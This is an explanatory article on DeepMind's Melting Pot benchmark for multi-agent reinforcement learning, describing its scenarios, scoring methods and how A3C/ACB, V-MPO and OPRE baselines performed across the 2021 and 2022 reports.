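# How standard reinforcement learning algorithms perform on Melting Pot

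## What does Melting Pot measure?

Melting Pot, a suite of games and tests from DeepMind, measures how much reward artificial agents collect when they play with others they have never met. A group of agents first learns a game together, and the test then puts members of that group into the same game with new co-players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite with 21 games and about 85 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 games and over 250 tests. Both papers also report results for several standard learning algorithms, as baselines for new methods.

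All of those algorithms use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error. At each step an agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and sometimes receives a reward, a number that the game's designers attach to certain events. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed so far. Training adjusts the policy to increase the agent's return, which is its total reward over one complete play of the game (an episode). In most Melting Pot games the agent sees an 88-by-88-pixel image of the part of the map around it, and nobody tells it the rules.

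In a multi-agent game, several agents act at once, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Their interests may conflict completely, as in rock-paper-scissors, or align completely, but in most Melting Pot games they partly conflict and partly align. The other players are part of each agent's environment, so a policy that earns a high reward with one set of co-players may earn little or none with another.

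Agents for such games are usually trained by self-play, in which they learn together by playing with and against one another or copies of themselves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned this way. But a group trained by self-play can fall into habits that work only within the group, and its training scores will still look excellent.

Researchers in image recognition guard against the equivalent problem by testing on pictures they held back from training. Doing the same for a game-playing agent normally means building a new game for each test, which is slow. Leibo and colleagues saw that if co-players are part of the environment, swapping them produces a new test with much less work.

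### Substrates, bots and scenarios

One example is the game Clean Up, in which seven players share a map with an apple orchard and a river. A player earns 1 point for each apple it collects. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, which slows the growth of apples and, past a certain level, stops it. Any player can clean the river, but the cleaning action reaches only a short distance, so a cleaner has to leave the orchard while the others keep eating. Everyone does better if somebody cleans, but each player does best when others do the cleaning. Players can also fire a beam that knocks another player out for 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode.

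In Melting Pot, a *substrate* is a game, including its map, objects, rules and rewards. The *focal population* is the group of trained agents under test. The *background population* consists of pre-trained co-players, or *bots*, which appear only at test time. A *scenario* is a substrate with bots in some player slots and focal agents in the rest.

The bots were also trained with reinforcement learning, but their designers usually gave them special rewards to bring out a particular behaviour. When no single reward could produce that behaviour, the designers trained several simple behaviours and wrote a short script to switch between them. Leibo and colleagues used this method to make a Clean Up bot that cleans only while other players are cleaning. They then watched candidate bots for 10 to 30 episodes and discarded those that did not behave as intended.

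The 2021 release has seven Clean Up scenarios with bots:

| Scenario | Focal players | Bots | What the bots do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | Clean the river and rarely eat |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Alternate every 250 steps, cleaning first |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Alternate every 250 steps, eating first |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | Cleans while at least one other player cleans |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | Clean while at least two other players clean |
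| 6 | 6 | 1 | Cleans while at least two other players clean |

The right response varies widely between scenarios. In scenario 0 the bots always clean, so a focal player should simply eat. In scenario 1 the focal players have to do all the cleaning while three free riders eat the apples. Agents that give up on cooperation as soon as another player fails to cooperate do badly in scenario 3, because the bots there start by eating and would have taken their turn at cleaning later. In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues kept these seven scenarios with the same player counts, made it harder to get the conditional cleaners to clean, and added two more scenarios.

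A scenario is in *resident mode* when focal players outnumber the bots, as in scenario 1, and in *visitor mode* when the bots outnumber the focal players, as in scenario 0. Some other substrates also have scenarios with equal numbers of each, which are in neither mode. Resident mode mostly tests whether a group's way of cooperating still works when a few strangers are present. Visitor mode often tests whether an agent can learn the customs of a group it has just joined.

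Leibo and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car maker to explain why agents need testing both as a minority and as a majority. The maker cannot know whether its cars will be a small share of the traffic or most of it, and they have to behave sensibly in either case. The number of agents matters because some habits can be harmless until many agents share them. One player that over-harvests a shared orchard may do little damage, while a whole group of them will strip it. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition on the suite, held in 2023, with the same requirement. Entrants did not know how many members of their population would be playing, and the population had to work regardless.

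### What the agents may learn beforehand

Researchers may train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but they are not allowed to train them with the bots used in the test. During training, an agent may see its co-players' observations and rewards. During the test, it no longer sees these, and its policy is fixed.

The physical game therefore stays familiar, but the other players change. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a population can do well only if self-play has already explored behaviour similar to that of the bots. Agents that have all become reliable cleaners by the end of training may have had little practice with a player who never cleans.

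The focal players in each test episode are also drawn at random from the focal population. In the baseline experiments on Clean Up, the same seven agents played together in every training episode. At test time each focal slot is filled by an independent draw, so one agent can fill two slots while another is left out.

Suppose two of the seven agents only clean the river and the other five only eat. This works well in training because both cleaners are always there. Scenario 1 has four focal slots and three bots that never clean. Each draw for a focal slot produces an eater with probability 5/7, so all four slots go to eaters, and nobody cleans the river, in about 26% of episodes, or (5/7)⁴.

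Leibo and colleagues penalize fixed specialization on purpose. Agents can still divide the work, but they have to sort it out during the episode by watching what the others are doing. (A separate test, the universalization scenario, goes further and gives every slot to copies of a single focal policy.)

### Per-capita return

The score on a scenario is the *focal per-capita return*, the mean total reward per episode, taken over the focal players only. In symbols:

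$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Here *N* is the number of player slots, *m* is the number of focal players, and *R*ᵢ is the total reward that player *i* collects in an episode. The symbol 𝔼 is the average over the random draws of players and the chance events in the game. The variable *c*ᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot, so the sum includes only the focal players' rewards.

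The focal per-capita return leaves out the background bots' rewards, which could distort the score. If the three focal players in Clean Up's scenario 0 collected 300 apples each and the four cleaning bots collected 10 each, the focal per-capita return would be 300. The mean over all seven players would be about 134, mainly because the designers built the bots to clean instead of eat. Agapiou and colleagues give another reason for not adding up everybody's rewards, which is that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is another's loss, the total is always zero however well the focal agents play.

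A population in which one agent eats everything has the same focal mean as one that shares equally, provided the total is the same. The focal mean also excludes what happens to the bots, even if the focal agents ruin them. Leibo and colleagues suggest the bots' per-capita return and how evenly it is spread among them as secondary measures, but the focal return is the primary score.

The *self-play score* is the per-capita return of agents that play only with the agents they trained with. Many people would take this for "the score on Melting Pot", and some papers report only results of this kind. *CoDreamer* (2024), a paper on agents that communicate while learning a model of their world, reports results on four of the suite's games. It leaves out the test scenarios, citing its focus on cooperation within a team. Those results are legitimate, but they don't measure how the agents would perform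 with strangers.

### The "in the Matrix" games

Eight of the 21 substrates in the 2021 release form a family whose names end in "in the Matrix". Each is a version of a matrix game in which the players move around. In a matrix game, two players each pick an option, and a table of payoffs determines what each gets. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues used, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each get less than two cooperators.

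In *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix*, eight players roam a map and pick up green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. An encounter happens when one player hits another with an "interaction beam". The game then turns each player's inventory into a mixed strategy, meaning a set of weights on the options. If a player holds ρᵢ resources of type *i*, the weight on option *i* is that player's share of the type:

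$$v_i = \frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}$$

The player who fired the beam is the row player and the target is the column player. The row player's reward is

$$r_{\text{row}} = v_{\text{row}}^{\top} A\, v_{\text{col}}, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

and in a symmetric game like this one the target's reward follows from the same table with the two players' places exchanged.

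Suppose the row player has collected three greens and one red, so its weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and its target has two of each. Against a half-and-half opponent, pure cooperation would earn 1.5 and pure defection 2.5, so the row player receives 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 1.75. The target receives 2.75. It earns more because it holds a larger share of red, just as defecting earns more in the textbook game.

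Unlike in the textbook game, players on the map can watch what others pick up, though they cannot see one another's inventories, and they can choose whom to approach and whom to avoid. This allows a variety of bots. Some always cooperate, some always defect, and others are "grim" reciprocators, which cooperate until a partner has defected on them (once or twice, depending on the scenario) and then defect against everybody for the rest of the episode.

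The focal return can reward exploitation as well as cooperation. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a single focal agent plays with seven bots that nearly always cooperate, and the highest-scoring policy is to exploit them. A high Melting Pot score therefore shows that agents do well for themselves among unfamiliar players, which requires cooperating in many scenarios and exploiting others in a few.

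The rules of an encounter changed between the two releases. In 2021, the player with the smaller reward normally lost its inventory and left the game for 200 steps while the winner carried on, so an episode had about four rounds. In 2022, both players leave, for 50 steps in the eight-player "Arena" versions and 5 steps in the new two-player "Repeated" versions, and both return with one resource of each type. Agapiou and colleagues also raised the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 4 to 5. Raw returns from the 2021 and 2022 versions of Prisoner's Dilemma are therefore not comparable.

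### Random agents, exploiters and the performance score

Raw returns are hard to compare across scenarios, even within one release. Three hundred apples might be a good result in one scenario and a poor one in another where bots do all the cleaning. Both baseline reports therefore add two reference agents to every comparison.

The *random agent* ignores what it sees and picks its actions uniformly at random. It gives a rough lower bound.

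The *exploiter* gives a rough upper bound. Unlike the algorithms under test, it is allowed to train directly on the test scenario, including the bots, for its own reward. It trains for up to a billion steps, the same budget those algorithms had on the substrate. Each scenario needs its own exploiter. In 2021 all the exploiters were A3C agents, a standard type. In 2022 Agapiou and colleagues used the same type under a new name, ACB, but replaced it with another algorithm, OPRE, on a group of scenarios where the ACB exploiter had learned nothing useful.

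The *performance score* then rescales the returns on each scenario so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

On each scenario, the agent with the lowest return scores 0 and the agent with the highest scores 1. In a hypothetical scenario, the random agent returns 10, algorithm A returns 40, algorithm B returns 70 and the exploiter returns 110. Algorithm A then scores (40 − 10)/(110 − 10) = 0.3, and algorithm B scores (70 − 10)/(110 − 10) = 0.6. The worst and best agents are usually the random agent and the exploiter, as they are here, but exceptions distort the scores on some games.

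Trivedi and colleagues used a different scale in the 2023 contest. They set 0 at the worst 2022 baseline score and 1 at the best, so an entry that scored above 1 had beaten the best baseline.

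## Which algorithms were tested, and how were they trained?

Leibo and colleagues tested the learning algorithms A3C, V-MPO and OPRE in 2021. Agapiou and colleagues tested the same three in 2022, after renaming A3C to ACB. A3C was a well-established general-purpose method. V-MPO was newer and had recently achieved high scores on single-player benchmarks. OPRE was the only one designed for games with several players. Both teams also trained *prosocial* variants, whose agents learn from the group's average reward instead of their own.

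All of these agents use almost the same neural network and differ mainly in how they update its weights from recorded play.

### The shared network

The game draws everything in squares 8 pixels wide, so the 88-by-88-pixel image shows an 11-by-11 window of squares. The agent sees nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to each side. The image first goes through two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across it. The first layer has 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels that move 8 pixels at a time, so each filter covers exactly one square at each position. The second layer has 32 filters, each covering 4 by 4 of those positions.

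Two ordinary layers of 64 units follow, and then an LSTM with 128 units, which carries a memory from one step to the next. This memory is important in Melting Pot because the weights are fixed during the test, so it is the only place an agent can store what it learns about its new co-players during an episode.

The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each available action, and a *value*, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from this point on. Researchers call this an actor-critic design, with the policy as the actor and the value estimate as the critic.

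### A3C, later ACB

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, short for "asynchronous advantage actor-critic". Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected, and less likely if it turned out worse.

The agent first plays *n* steps and adds up what it received:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(x_{t+n})$$

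Here *r*ₜ is the reward that follows the action at step *t*, *x*ₜ is what the agent has observed up to that step, and *V* is the critic's estimate. The last term estimates all the reward after the *n* steps. The discount γ, which gives later rewards less weight, was 0.99 in both reports, so a reward 100 steps away is weighted at 37% and one 250 steps away at about 8%. In Clean Up, cleaning the river now produces apples later, so this discount lowers the estimated value of cleaning.

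The *advantage* is the difference between this result and what the critic predicted:

$$A_t = G_t - V(x_t)$$

Suppose the critic predicts 5, the agent eats one apple on the third step, and the critic again predicts 5 after that step. Then *G* is 0.99² × 1 + 0.99³ × 5, or about 5.83, and the advantage is 0.83, so training makes the first action somewhat more likely.

The full loss, which training tries to make small, has three terms:

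$$\mathcal{L} = -A_t \log \pi(a_t \mid x_t) + \kappa\,\big(G_t - V(x_t)\big)^2 - \beta\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_t)\big)$$

The first term changes the policy π, where *a*ₜ is the action the agent took. Training treats the advantage as a constant here, so this term adjusts only the action's probability. The second term, the value loss, pulls the critic's estimate towards what happened. Its weight κ was 0.5 in 2021 and 1.0 in 2022.

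The third term, the entropy bonus, slightly rewards the agent for being unpredictable, which keeps it from settling too early on a mediocre policy. Entropy, *H* = −Σ π(*a*) log π(*a*), is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the agent always picks the same one. The bonus's weight β was 0.003 in both reports.

"Asynchronous" refers to how Mnih and colleagues gathered the data, by running many copies of the agent in parallel on one machine, each in its own copy of the game. Successive moments of a single game are similar, and learning from them in order is unstable. Parallel copies are in different situations at any given time, so their data are more varied.

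The Melting Pot baselines instead used separate programs, called actors, to play the game and send recordings to a learner, which updated the weights. This design and the learning rule come from IMPALA (Espeholt et al., 2018). Agapiou and colleagues gave this as part of the reason for the new name ACB (Actor-Critic Baseline), since the agent had changed so much from the original A3C.

With separate actors, the recordings always come from a slightly outdated policy. The IMPALA learning rule corrects for this with a method called V-trace, which Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, write as:

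$$G_t = V(x_t) + \sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1} \gamma^{k-t} \Big(\prod_{i=t}^{k} c_i\Big)\, \delta_k, \qquad \delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k)$$

Each δ is the critic's error on a single step. Each *c*ᵢ is the probability the learner's current policy gives the recorded action, divided by the probability the actor's older policy gave it, capped at 1. If the current policy is half as likely to take that action, *c*ᵢ is 0.5 and the errors from that step onwards count half as much. When the two policies agree, every *c*ᵢ is 1 and the formula reduces to the sum above.

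A3C and ACB also have an extra loss, contrastive predictive coding (Oord et al., 2018), which trains the network to tell nearby moments of an episode apart using the LSTM's memory. Frames a few steps apart can look almost identical, so this pushes the network to keep track of small differences. The loss doesn't depend on the game's rewards, so the network can learn from it even while the agent is earning nothing.

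Both reports describe this loss only as part of A3C or ACB. A gap between ACB and V-MPO could therefore come from the extra loss as well as from the policy update rule.

### PopArt

The size of A3C's updates depends on the size of the rewards. An agent that has learned to collect hundreds of apples gets far larger updates than one that rarely finds any. The entropy bonus has a fixed weight, so it may barely affect the first agent's updates but dominate the second's. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) showed that the problem is worse in the lower layers of a network trained on squared errors, where doubling the targets makes the updates four times as large.

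Their solution, PopArt, stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". Hessel and colleagues adapted it to actor-critic agents, and both Melting Pot reports cite that version. The learner keeps a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ of the returns *G*:

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\mu + \lambda G, \qquad \nu \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\nu + \lambda G^2, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\nu - \mu^2}$$

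Here ν is the running mean of the squared returns, and the step size λ sets how fast the statistics follow new data. The critic now outputs a normalized value *n*(*x*), and the real estimate is *V*(*x*) = σ*n*(*x*) + μ. The policy update then uses

$$\frac{G_t - \mu}{\sigma} - n(x_t) = \frac{G_t - V(x_t)}{\sigma}$$

This is the ordinary advantage divided by the typical spread of returns, so updates stay about the same size whether an agent earns 2 or 200 points per episode.

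This rescaling is the "Art" half. It would cause trouble by itself, because every change in μ and σ would also change all of the critic's estimates. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 2 and the network outputs 0.5, which means a value of 11. If the statistics move to μ = 12 and σ = 4, the same output would suddenly mean 14, although the agent has learned nothing new about this situation. The "Pop" half prevents this by adjusting the weights *w* and offset *b* of the critic's last layer at the same moment:

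$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

where the primes mark the new values. In the example the output becomes −0.25, and 4 × (−0.25) + 12 is again 11.

Hessel and colleagues tested PopArt by training one agent on 57 Atari games at once. Without PopArt, the agent's median score was about 60% of a human player's when the researchers capped every reward at 1, and 0.3% when they left the rewards unchanged. With PopArt, it was about 111% with capped rewards and 107% with unchanged ones.

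Melting Pot trains separate agents for each substrate, so no agent has to cope with several reward scales. But Agapiou and colleagues note that an agent's rewards can grow by several orders of magnitude during training, and that PopArt let them use the same settings on every substrate. They set PopArt's λ to 0.001. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a result which implies that, with this setting, a rescaled return is never further from zero than about 32, however extreme the raw return.

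### V-MPO

*V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) introduced the algorithm with PopArt already included. V-MPO was meant to fix two weaknesses of methods like A3C, whose updates are noisy and whose entropy bonus needs careful tuning to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few actions. It instead identifies which recent actions are worth repeating, then trains the policy to imitate them in small steps.

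The learner computes the advantage of every action in a batch of recorded play, just as A3C does. It then throws away the half with the lowest advantages. Song and colleagues found that this improved learning substantially. Each remaining action gets a weight:

$$\psi_j = \frac{\exp(A_j/\eta)}{\sum_{k \in \text{top half}} \exp(A_k/\eta)}$$

This formula is a *softmax*, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting larger weights. The temperature η controls how much of the weight goes to the best actions.

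If four actions have advantages of 2, 1, −1 and −3, V-MPO drops the last two. At a temperature of η = 1, the remaining two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The weights become 0.88 and 0.12 at η = 0.5, and 0.55 and 0.45 at η = 5.

The policy loss then makes the weighted actions more likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\sum_{j \in \text{top half}} \psi_j \log \pi(a_j \mid x_j)$$

A3C would make its largest update for the action with an advantage of −3, lowering that action's probability. V-MPO leaves that action out of its policy update, so the action's probability falls only because the probabilities of other actions rise.

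The temperature is not fixed by hand. The algorithm learns it together with the policy, through a loss of its own:

$$\mathcal{L}_\eta = \eta\,\epsilon_\eta + \eta \log\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j \in \text{top half}} \exp(A_j/\eta)\Big]$$

*M* is the number of actions kept. The constant ε_η limits how far the weights can move from equal weighting, so a few lucky results cannot dominate the update.

A second limit applies to the policy itself. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

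$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

V-MPO generates the recorded play with an older copy of the policy, called the target policy. It measures how far the new policy has moved from the target policy by their KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. This divergence has to stay below a small limit, on average over the recorded situations. The algorithm enforces the limit with a penalty weighted by α, raising α when the divergence exceeds the limit and lowering α when the divergence is below it.

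Agapiou and colleagues set the limit at 0.01 and refreshed the target policy every ten updates. A policy that chooses evenly between two actions can therefore shift to about 57% and 43% before reaching the limit.

V-MPO had performed well before Melting Pot. Song and colleagues ran it 24 times on the 57 Atari games with different settings, and each run beat the best run of an IMPALA agent with PopArt. But all of their experiments had a single learning agent, so they don't show how V-MPO performs when every agent in a group is learning at once. Their Atari agent also had a much deeper image-processing network than the Melting Pot agent, and its LSTM had 256 units, twice as many.

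### OPRE

Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues designed OPRE, short for "options as responses", for spatial versions of rock-paper-scissors (*Options as Responses*, 2019). In the two-player version, Running with Scissors, each player gathers resources and then confronts the other, much as in the "in the Matrix" games. A player who loses may have chosen the wrong strategy, or may have chosen well and carried it out badly. An ordinary agent cannot easily tell which happened, so after losing with rock to paper it may change how it collects rocks.

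OPRE separates the two decisions. It has 16 *options*, each a complete policy with its own output layers on top of the LSTM. A higher-level part of the agent blends all 16, choosing new weights at every step. *RPM* (2022), a later paper on multi-agent training that built its own version of OPRE, points out that these options differ from those in most hierarchical reinforcement learning, which start, run for a while and stop. OPRE has no explicit rule for starting or stopping an option.

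During training only, the critic also receives the co-players' observations, written *x*′. A part of the network called *q* turns them into 16 weights, one per option, and the critic's estimate is a weighted average:

$$V(x_{\le t}, x'_t) = \sum_{z=1}^{16} q(z \mid x'_t)\; v_z(x_{\le t})$$

Here *z* numbers the options, *x*_≤t is everything the agent itself has observed so far, and *v*_z is the value estimate for option *z*. To predict rewards well, *q* has to sort the co-players' situations into groups that matter for the outcome, such as "my opponent is collecting rock".

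The same weights then define a policy for training:

$$\pi_{\text{train}}(a \mid x_{\le t}, x'_t) = \sum_{z=1}^{16} q(z \mid x'_t)\; \pi_z(a \mid x_{\le t})$$

where π_z is the policy of option *z*. The agent can't use this policy in play, since it cannot see what its opponents see. It acts with a second set of weights, *p*, that depends only on its own observations:

$$\pi_{\text{act}}(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{z=1}^{16} p(z \mid x_{\le t})\; \pi_z(a \mid x_{\le t})$$

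Training reduces the KL divergence from *q* to *p*. Suppose there are two relevant options, collecting paper and collecting scissors, and the opponent's view shows it gathering rocks, so *q* gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that has seen nothing yet may have *p* at 0.5 and 0.5, so the divergence is 0.37. Once it notices that rocks are missing, *p* may be 0.8 and 0.2, and the divergence drops to 0.04. Over many episodes, the agent learns to infer its opponent's plan from its own view.

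The rewards train the options through the training policy, but Vezhnevets and colleagues blocked that signal from reaching *q*. If the agent loses by playing rock against paper, the rock option stays the same, but the estimate of when rock is a good choice changes. They also added loss terms that encourage the agent to switch options rarely within an episode and use a variety of them across episodes.

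When a trained agent was forced to use a single option for a whole episode, one option mostly collected rock, another paper and another scissors, while a few specialized in watching or tagging the opponent. Some options were near duplicates. In one recorded game against a player that always collects rock, the agent crossed the map and looked at the rock field. Its option weights changed sharply at that moment, and it then gathered paper and won.

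Vezhnevets and colleagues also ran a test similar to Melting Pot's, in which they trained agents by self-play and then put them against unfamiliar opponents, each committed to rock, paper or scissors. Ordinary agents did little better than chance. OPRE won most of its games, though by smaller margins than agents trained directly against those opponents.

That result made OPRE a natural candidate for the Melting Pot baselines, but the result came from two purely competitive games with a rock-paper-scissors structure. Most Melting Pot substrates have neither feature. Vezhnevets and colleagues also acknowledge a built-in limit of OPRE. If the agent's own view lacks the necessary clues, *p* can never match *q*, and the options may learn from situations that the agent cannot recognize in play.

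### The prosocial variants

A *selfish* agent learns from its own reward. Its prosocial counterpart uses the same algorithm, but each agent's reward at every step becomes the average over all *N* players:

$$r^{\text{prosocial}}_{i,t} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_{j,t}$$

Every agent in the group receives the same reward, so an agent can no longer tell from its reward which player earned it, or whether it earned anything itself. In seven-player Clean Up, a selfish agent gets 1 point for eating an apple and nothing when another player eats one. A prosocial agent gets 1/7 of a point in both cases.

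This gives the agent a reason to clean the river. If its cleaning lets the others eat ten more apples, a selfish cleaner earns nothing from them and a prosocial one earns about 1.43 points. But a prosocial agent that stands idle while the other six eat 14 apples earns 2 points, and nothing in that reward indicates that it was useless. (When this trade-off pays off in the tests is the subject of a later section.)

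On zero-sum substrates this average is always zero, so a prosocial agent would have nothing to learn from, and Leibo and colleagues trained no prosocial variants there. Prosocial agents receive the shared reward only in training and are scored in the test like all the others.

Training on the group's reward was already established by 2021, and both Melting Pot reports cite Claus and Boutilier (1998) and Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) for its earlier use in collaborative games and social dilemmas. Peysakhovich and Lerer used a two-player spatial version of the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts one alone gets nothing. Leibo and colleagues wanted to know whether agents trained this way would also do well with partners from outside the group.

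### What changed between 2021 and 2022

In both reports every agent trained for a billion steps on each substrate. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, as most do, that amounts to a million episodes. Much else about the training changed:

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs per substrate | 1 | 3 |
| Algorithms with PopArt | V-MPO | ACB, V-MPO and OPRE |
| Tuning of settings | None | On a few substrates |
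| How OPRE's critic combines co-players' views | Places them side by side | Averages them |
| Agents trained on a two-player substrate | 2 | 4 or 5 on some, 2 on others |
| Learning rate, A3C/ACB | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Learning rate, V-MPO | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| Learning rate, OPRE | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| Hardware for learning | GPU | Six TPU chips |

The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights. In 2021 Leibo and colleagues took it and the other settings from the algorithms' original papers without tuning them. This seems to treat the algorithms equally, but the original settings suited other games and, for V-MPO, a larger network.

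In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues had to adjust the settings again because of the move to TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. They tuned each algorithm on a limited set of substrates, within a limited computing budget. They tuned for the group's total return when the agents played with one another and for the return of an exploiter, but not for the scores with unfamiliar co-players. This keeps the tuning separate from the result that the benchmark measures, but it also means that nobody searched for the settings that work best with unfamiliar co-players.

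The change to OPRE's critic matters most in large groups. The network condenses each co-player's view into 64 numbers. In a seven-player game, concatenating the six co-players' numbers would give the critic 384 inputs, while averaging them gives it 64, regardless of group size. However, averaging also makes it harder to distinguish one player doing something extreme from several doing it mildly. Agapiou and colleagues think that the averaging probably limits OPRE in games with many players.

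The original OPRE work by Vezhnevets and colleagues included a five-player game, where they added up the processed views of the four opponents. Both reports wrongly say that the work had only one other player.

Two-player games needed training groups of more than two agents, because otherwise each agent would meet only one partner during training. In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues trained five agents on most of the two-player "in the Matrix" substrates and on Coins, and drew two of them for each episode, so every agent had four different partners. On *Bach or Stravinsky in the Matrix: Repeated*, whose two players have different roles, they trained two agents for each role.

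Results from only a few runs deserve less confidence, because each run starts from random weights and two runs of the same algorithm can behave quite differently, especially when several agents are learning at once. The 2021 report has one run for each algorithm on each substrate, so a gap between two algorithms on a single substrate may be luck. Three runs give a rough idea of the spread. Vezhnevets and colleagues repeated their self-play experiment five times, with six agents each time.

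The three algorithms also ranked differently in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues suspect that PopArt explains most of ACB's improvement, since in 2021 V-MPO used it and A3C did not. That is plausible, but the hardware, settings, substrates and scenarios also changed, and neither report includes a run of the 2022 ACB agent without PopArt.

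## Which algorithm scored best?

The two baseline reports give different rankings. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues ranked V-MPO first, OPRE second and A3C last. In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues ranked ACB (the newer version of A3C) first, V-MPO second and OPRE last.

Both rankings use the average performance score, so an algorithm can win by being slightly better in every game or far better in a few. V-MPO won in 2021 by being far better in a few games, as the raw returns show.

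### King of the Hill

In *King of the Hill*, two teams of four fight over an area in the centre of the map called the hill. Teams claim floor by painting it, and a team controls the hill when it holds more than 80% of the hill's floor. For each step that a team controls the hill, each of its members earns 1 point and each opponent loses 1, so the game is zero-sum. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a player's return can range from about −1,000 to 1,000.

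Some of the bots learned from this reward, and others from an altered one given only for knocking out an opponent while their own team held the hill. In scenarios 0 to 2, four focal agents play against four bots. In scenarios 3 to 5, one focal agent joins three bots against four more of the same kind.

| Scenario | Bots | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | V-MPO, normal reward | −969.5 | −978.2 | −3.2 | −990.4 |
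| 1 | A3C, altered reward | −895.0 | −942.4 | 627.8 | −990.6 |
| 2 | V-MPO, altered reward | −976.5 | −987.6 | −155.9 | −990.6 |
| 3 | V-MPO, normal reward | −535.4 | −547.7 | −55.4 | −603.8 |
| 4 | A3C, altered reward | −44.6 | −12.2 | 402.4 | −144.8 |
| 5 | V-MPO, altered reward | −598.7 | −630.7 | −38.9 | −652.5 |

In scenario 1, the V-MPO team held the hill for about 628 more steps than its opponents. The A3C and OPRE teams lost by around 900 steps, not much better than four players choosing actions at random. V-MPO's near-draw in scenario 0 makes sense, because its opponents had learned with the same algorithm from the same reward.

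The bots in scenario 1 are also A3C agents, and they beat the focal A3C agents by a wide margin. A3C can evidently produce a strong King of the Hill player when it learns from the altered reward, but it failed to do so in self-play with the game's own reward. The training scores could not have revealed this failure, because the self-play score in a zero-sum game is always 0.

### Chemistry and the mixed-motive games

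V-MPO won by a similar margin in *Chemistry: Branched Chain Reaction*, where players carry molecules around the map to set off reactions and have to alternate between two of these reactions. On scenario 0, V-MPO earned 100.8, A3C 24.5 and OPRE 4.1. The order was the same in the other three scenarios, and V-MPO earned at least 14 times as much as OPRE in all four.

Here the gap already existed in training, where the self-play scores were 177.6 for V-MPO, 30.6 for A3C and 5.1 for OPRE. V-MPO did better with unfamiliar agents because it had learned the game and OPRE mostly hadn't.

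In *Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles*, a related game in which the players have to keep two cycles of reactions running, OPRE had the highest self-play score of the three (237.9, against 185.6 for V-MPO and 82.3 for A3C) and beat V-MPO in three of the four scenarios. No obvious feature of OPRE's design explains why it would do best of the three at one chemistry game and so badly at the other. The difference could be entirely due to luck, since each number comes from a single training run.

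A3C, OPRE and V-MPO scored similarly in most mixed-motive games, where players' interests partly conflict and partly align. When six focal agents met two defecting bots in *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix*, A3C earned a return of 7.4, OPRE 7.3 and V-MPO 7.0. When one focal agent joined seven bots that try to take advantage of cooperative players in *Chicken in the Matrix*, A3C earned 14.1, OPRE 13.2 and V-MPO 13.9.

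In one exception, A3C earned 52.3 and V-MPO earned 33.3 as a lone visitor among grim reciprocators that forgive one defection. In another, *Commons Harvest: Closed*, where players can guard rooms full of apples, V-MPO earned about twice as much as the other two algorithms in every scenario.

### How much one game can change the order

Leibo and colleagues warned that the ranking depends on how much each scenario contributes to the overall score, and that they had made only a simple evaluation. Readers can use the returns printed in the paper to check how much the weighting affects the ranking.

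The scores below are recalculated from those returns. They cover the 82 scenarios with bots, averaged within each game and then across the 21 games. They exclude the universalization scenarios and, on the zero-sum games, all prosocial agents.

| Game | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| King of the Hill | 0.09 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Chemistry: Branched Chain Reaction | 0.22 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
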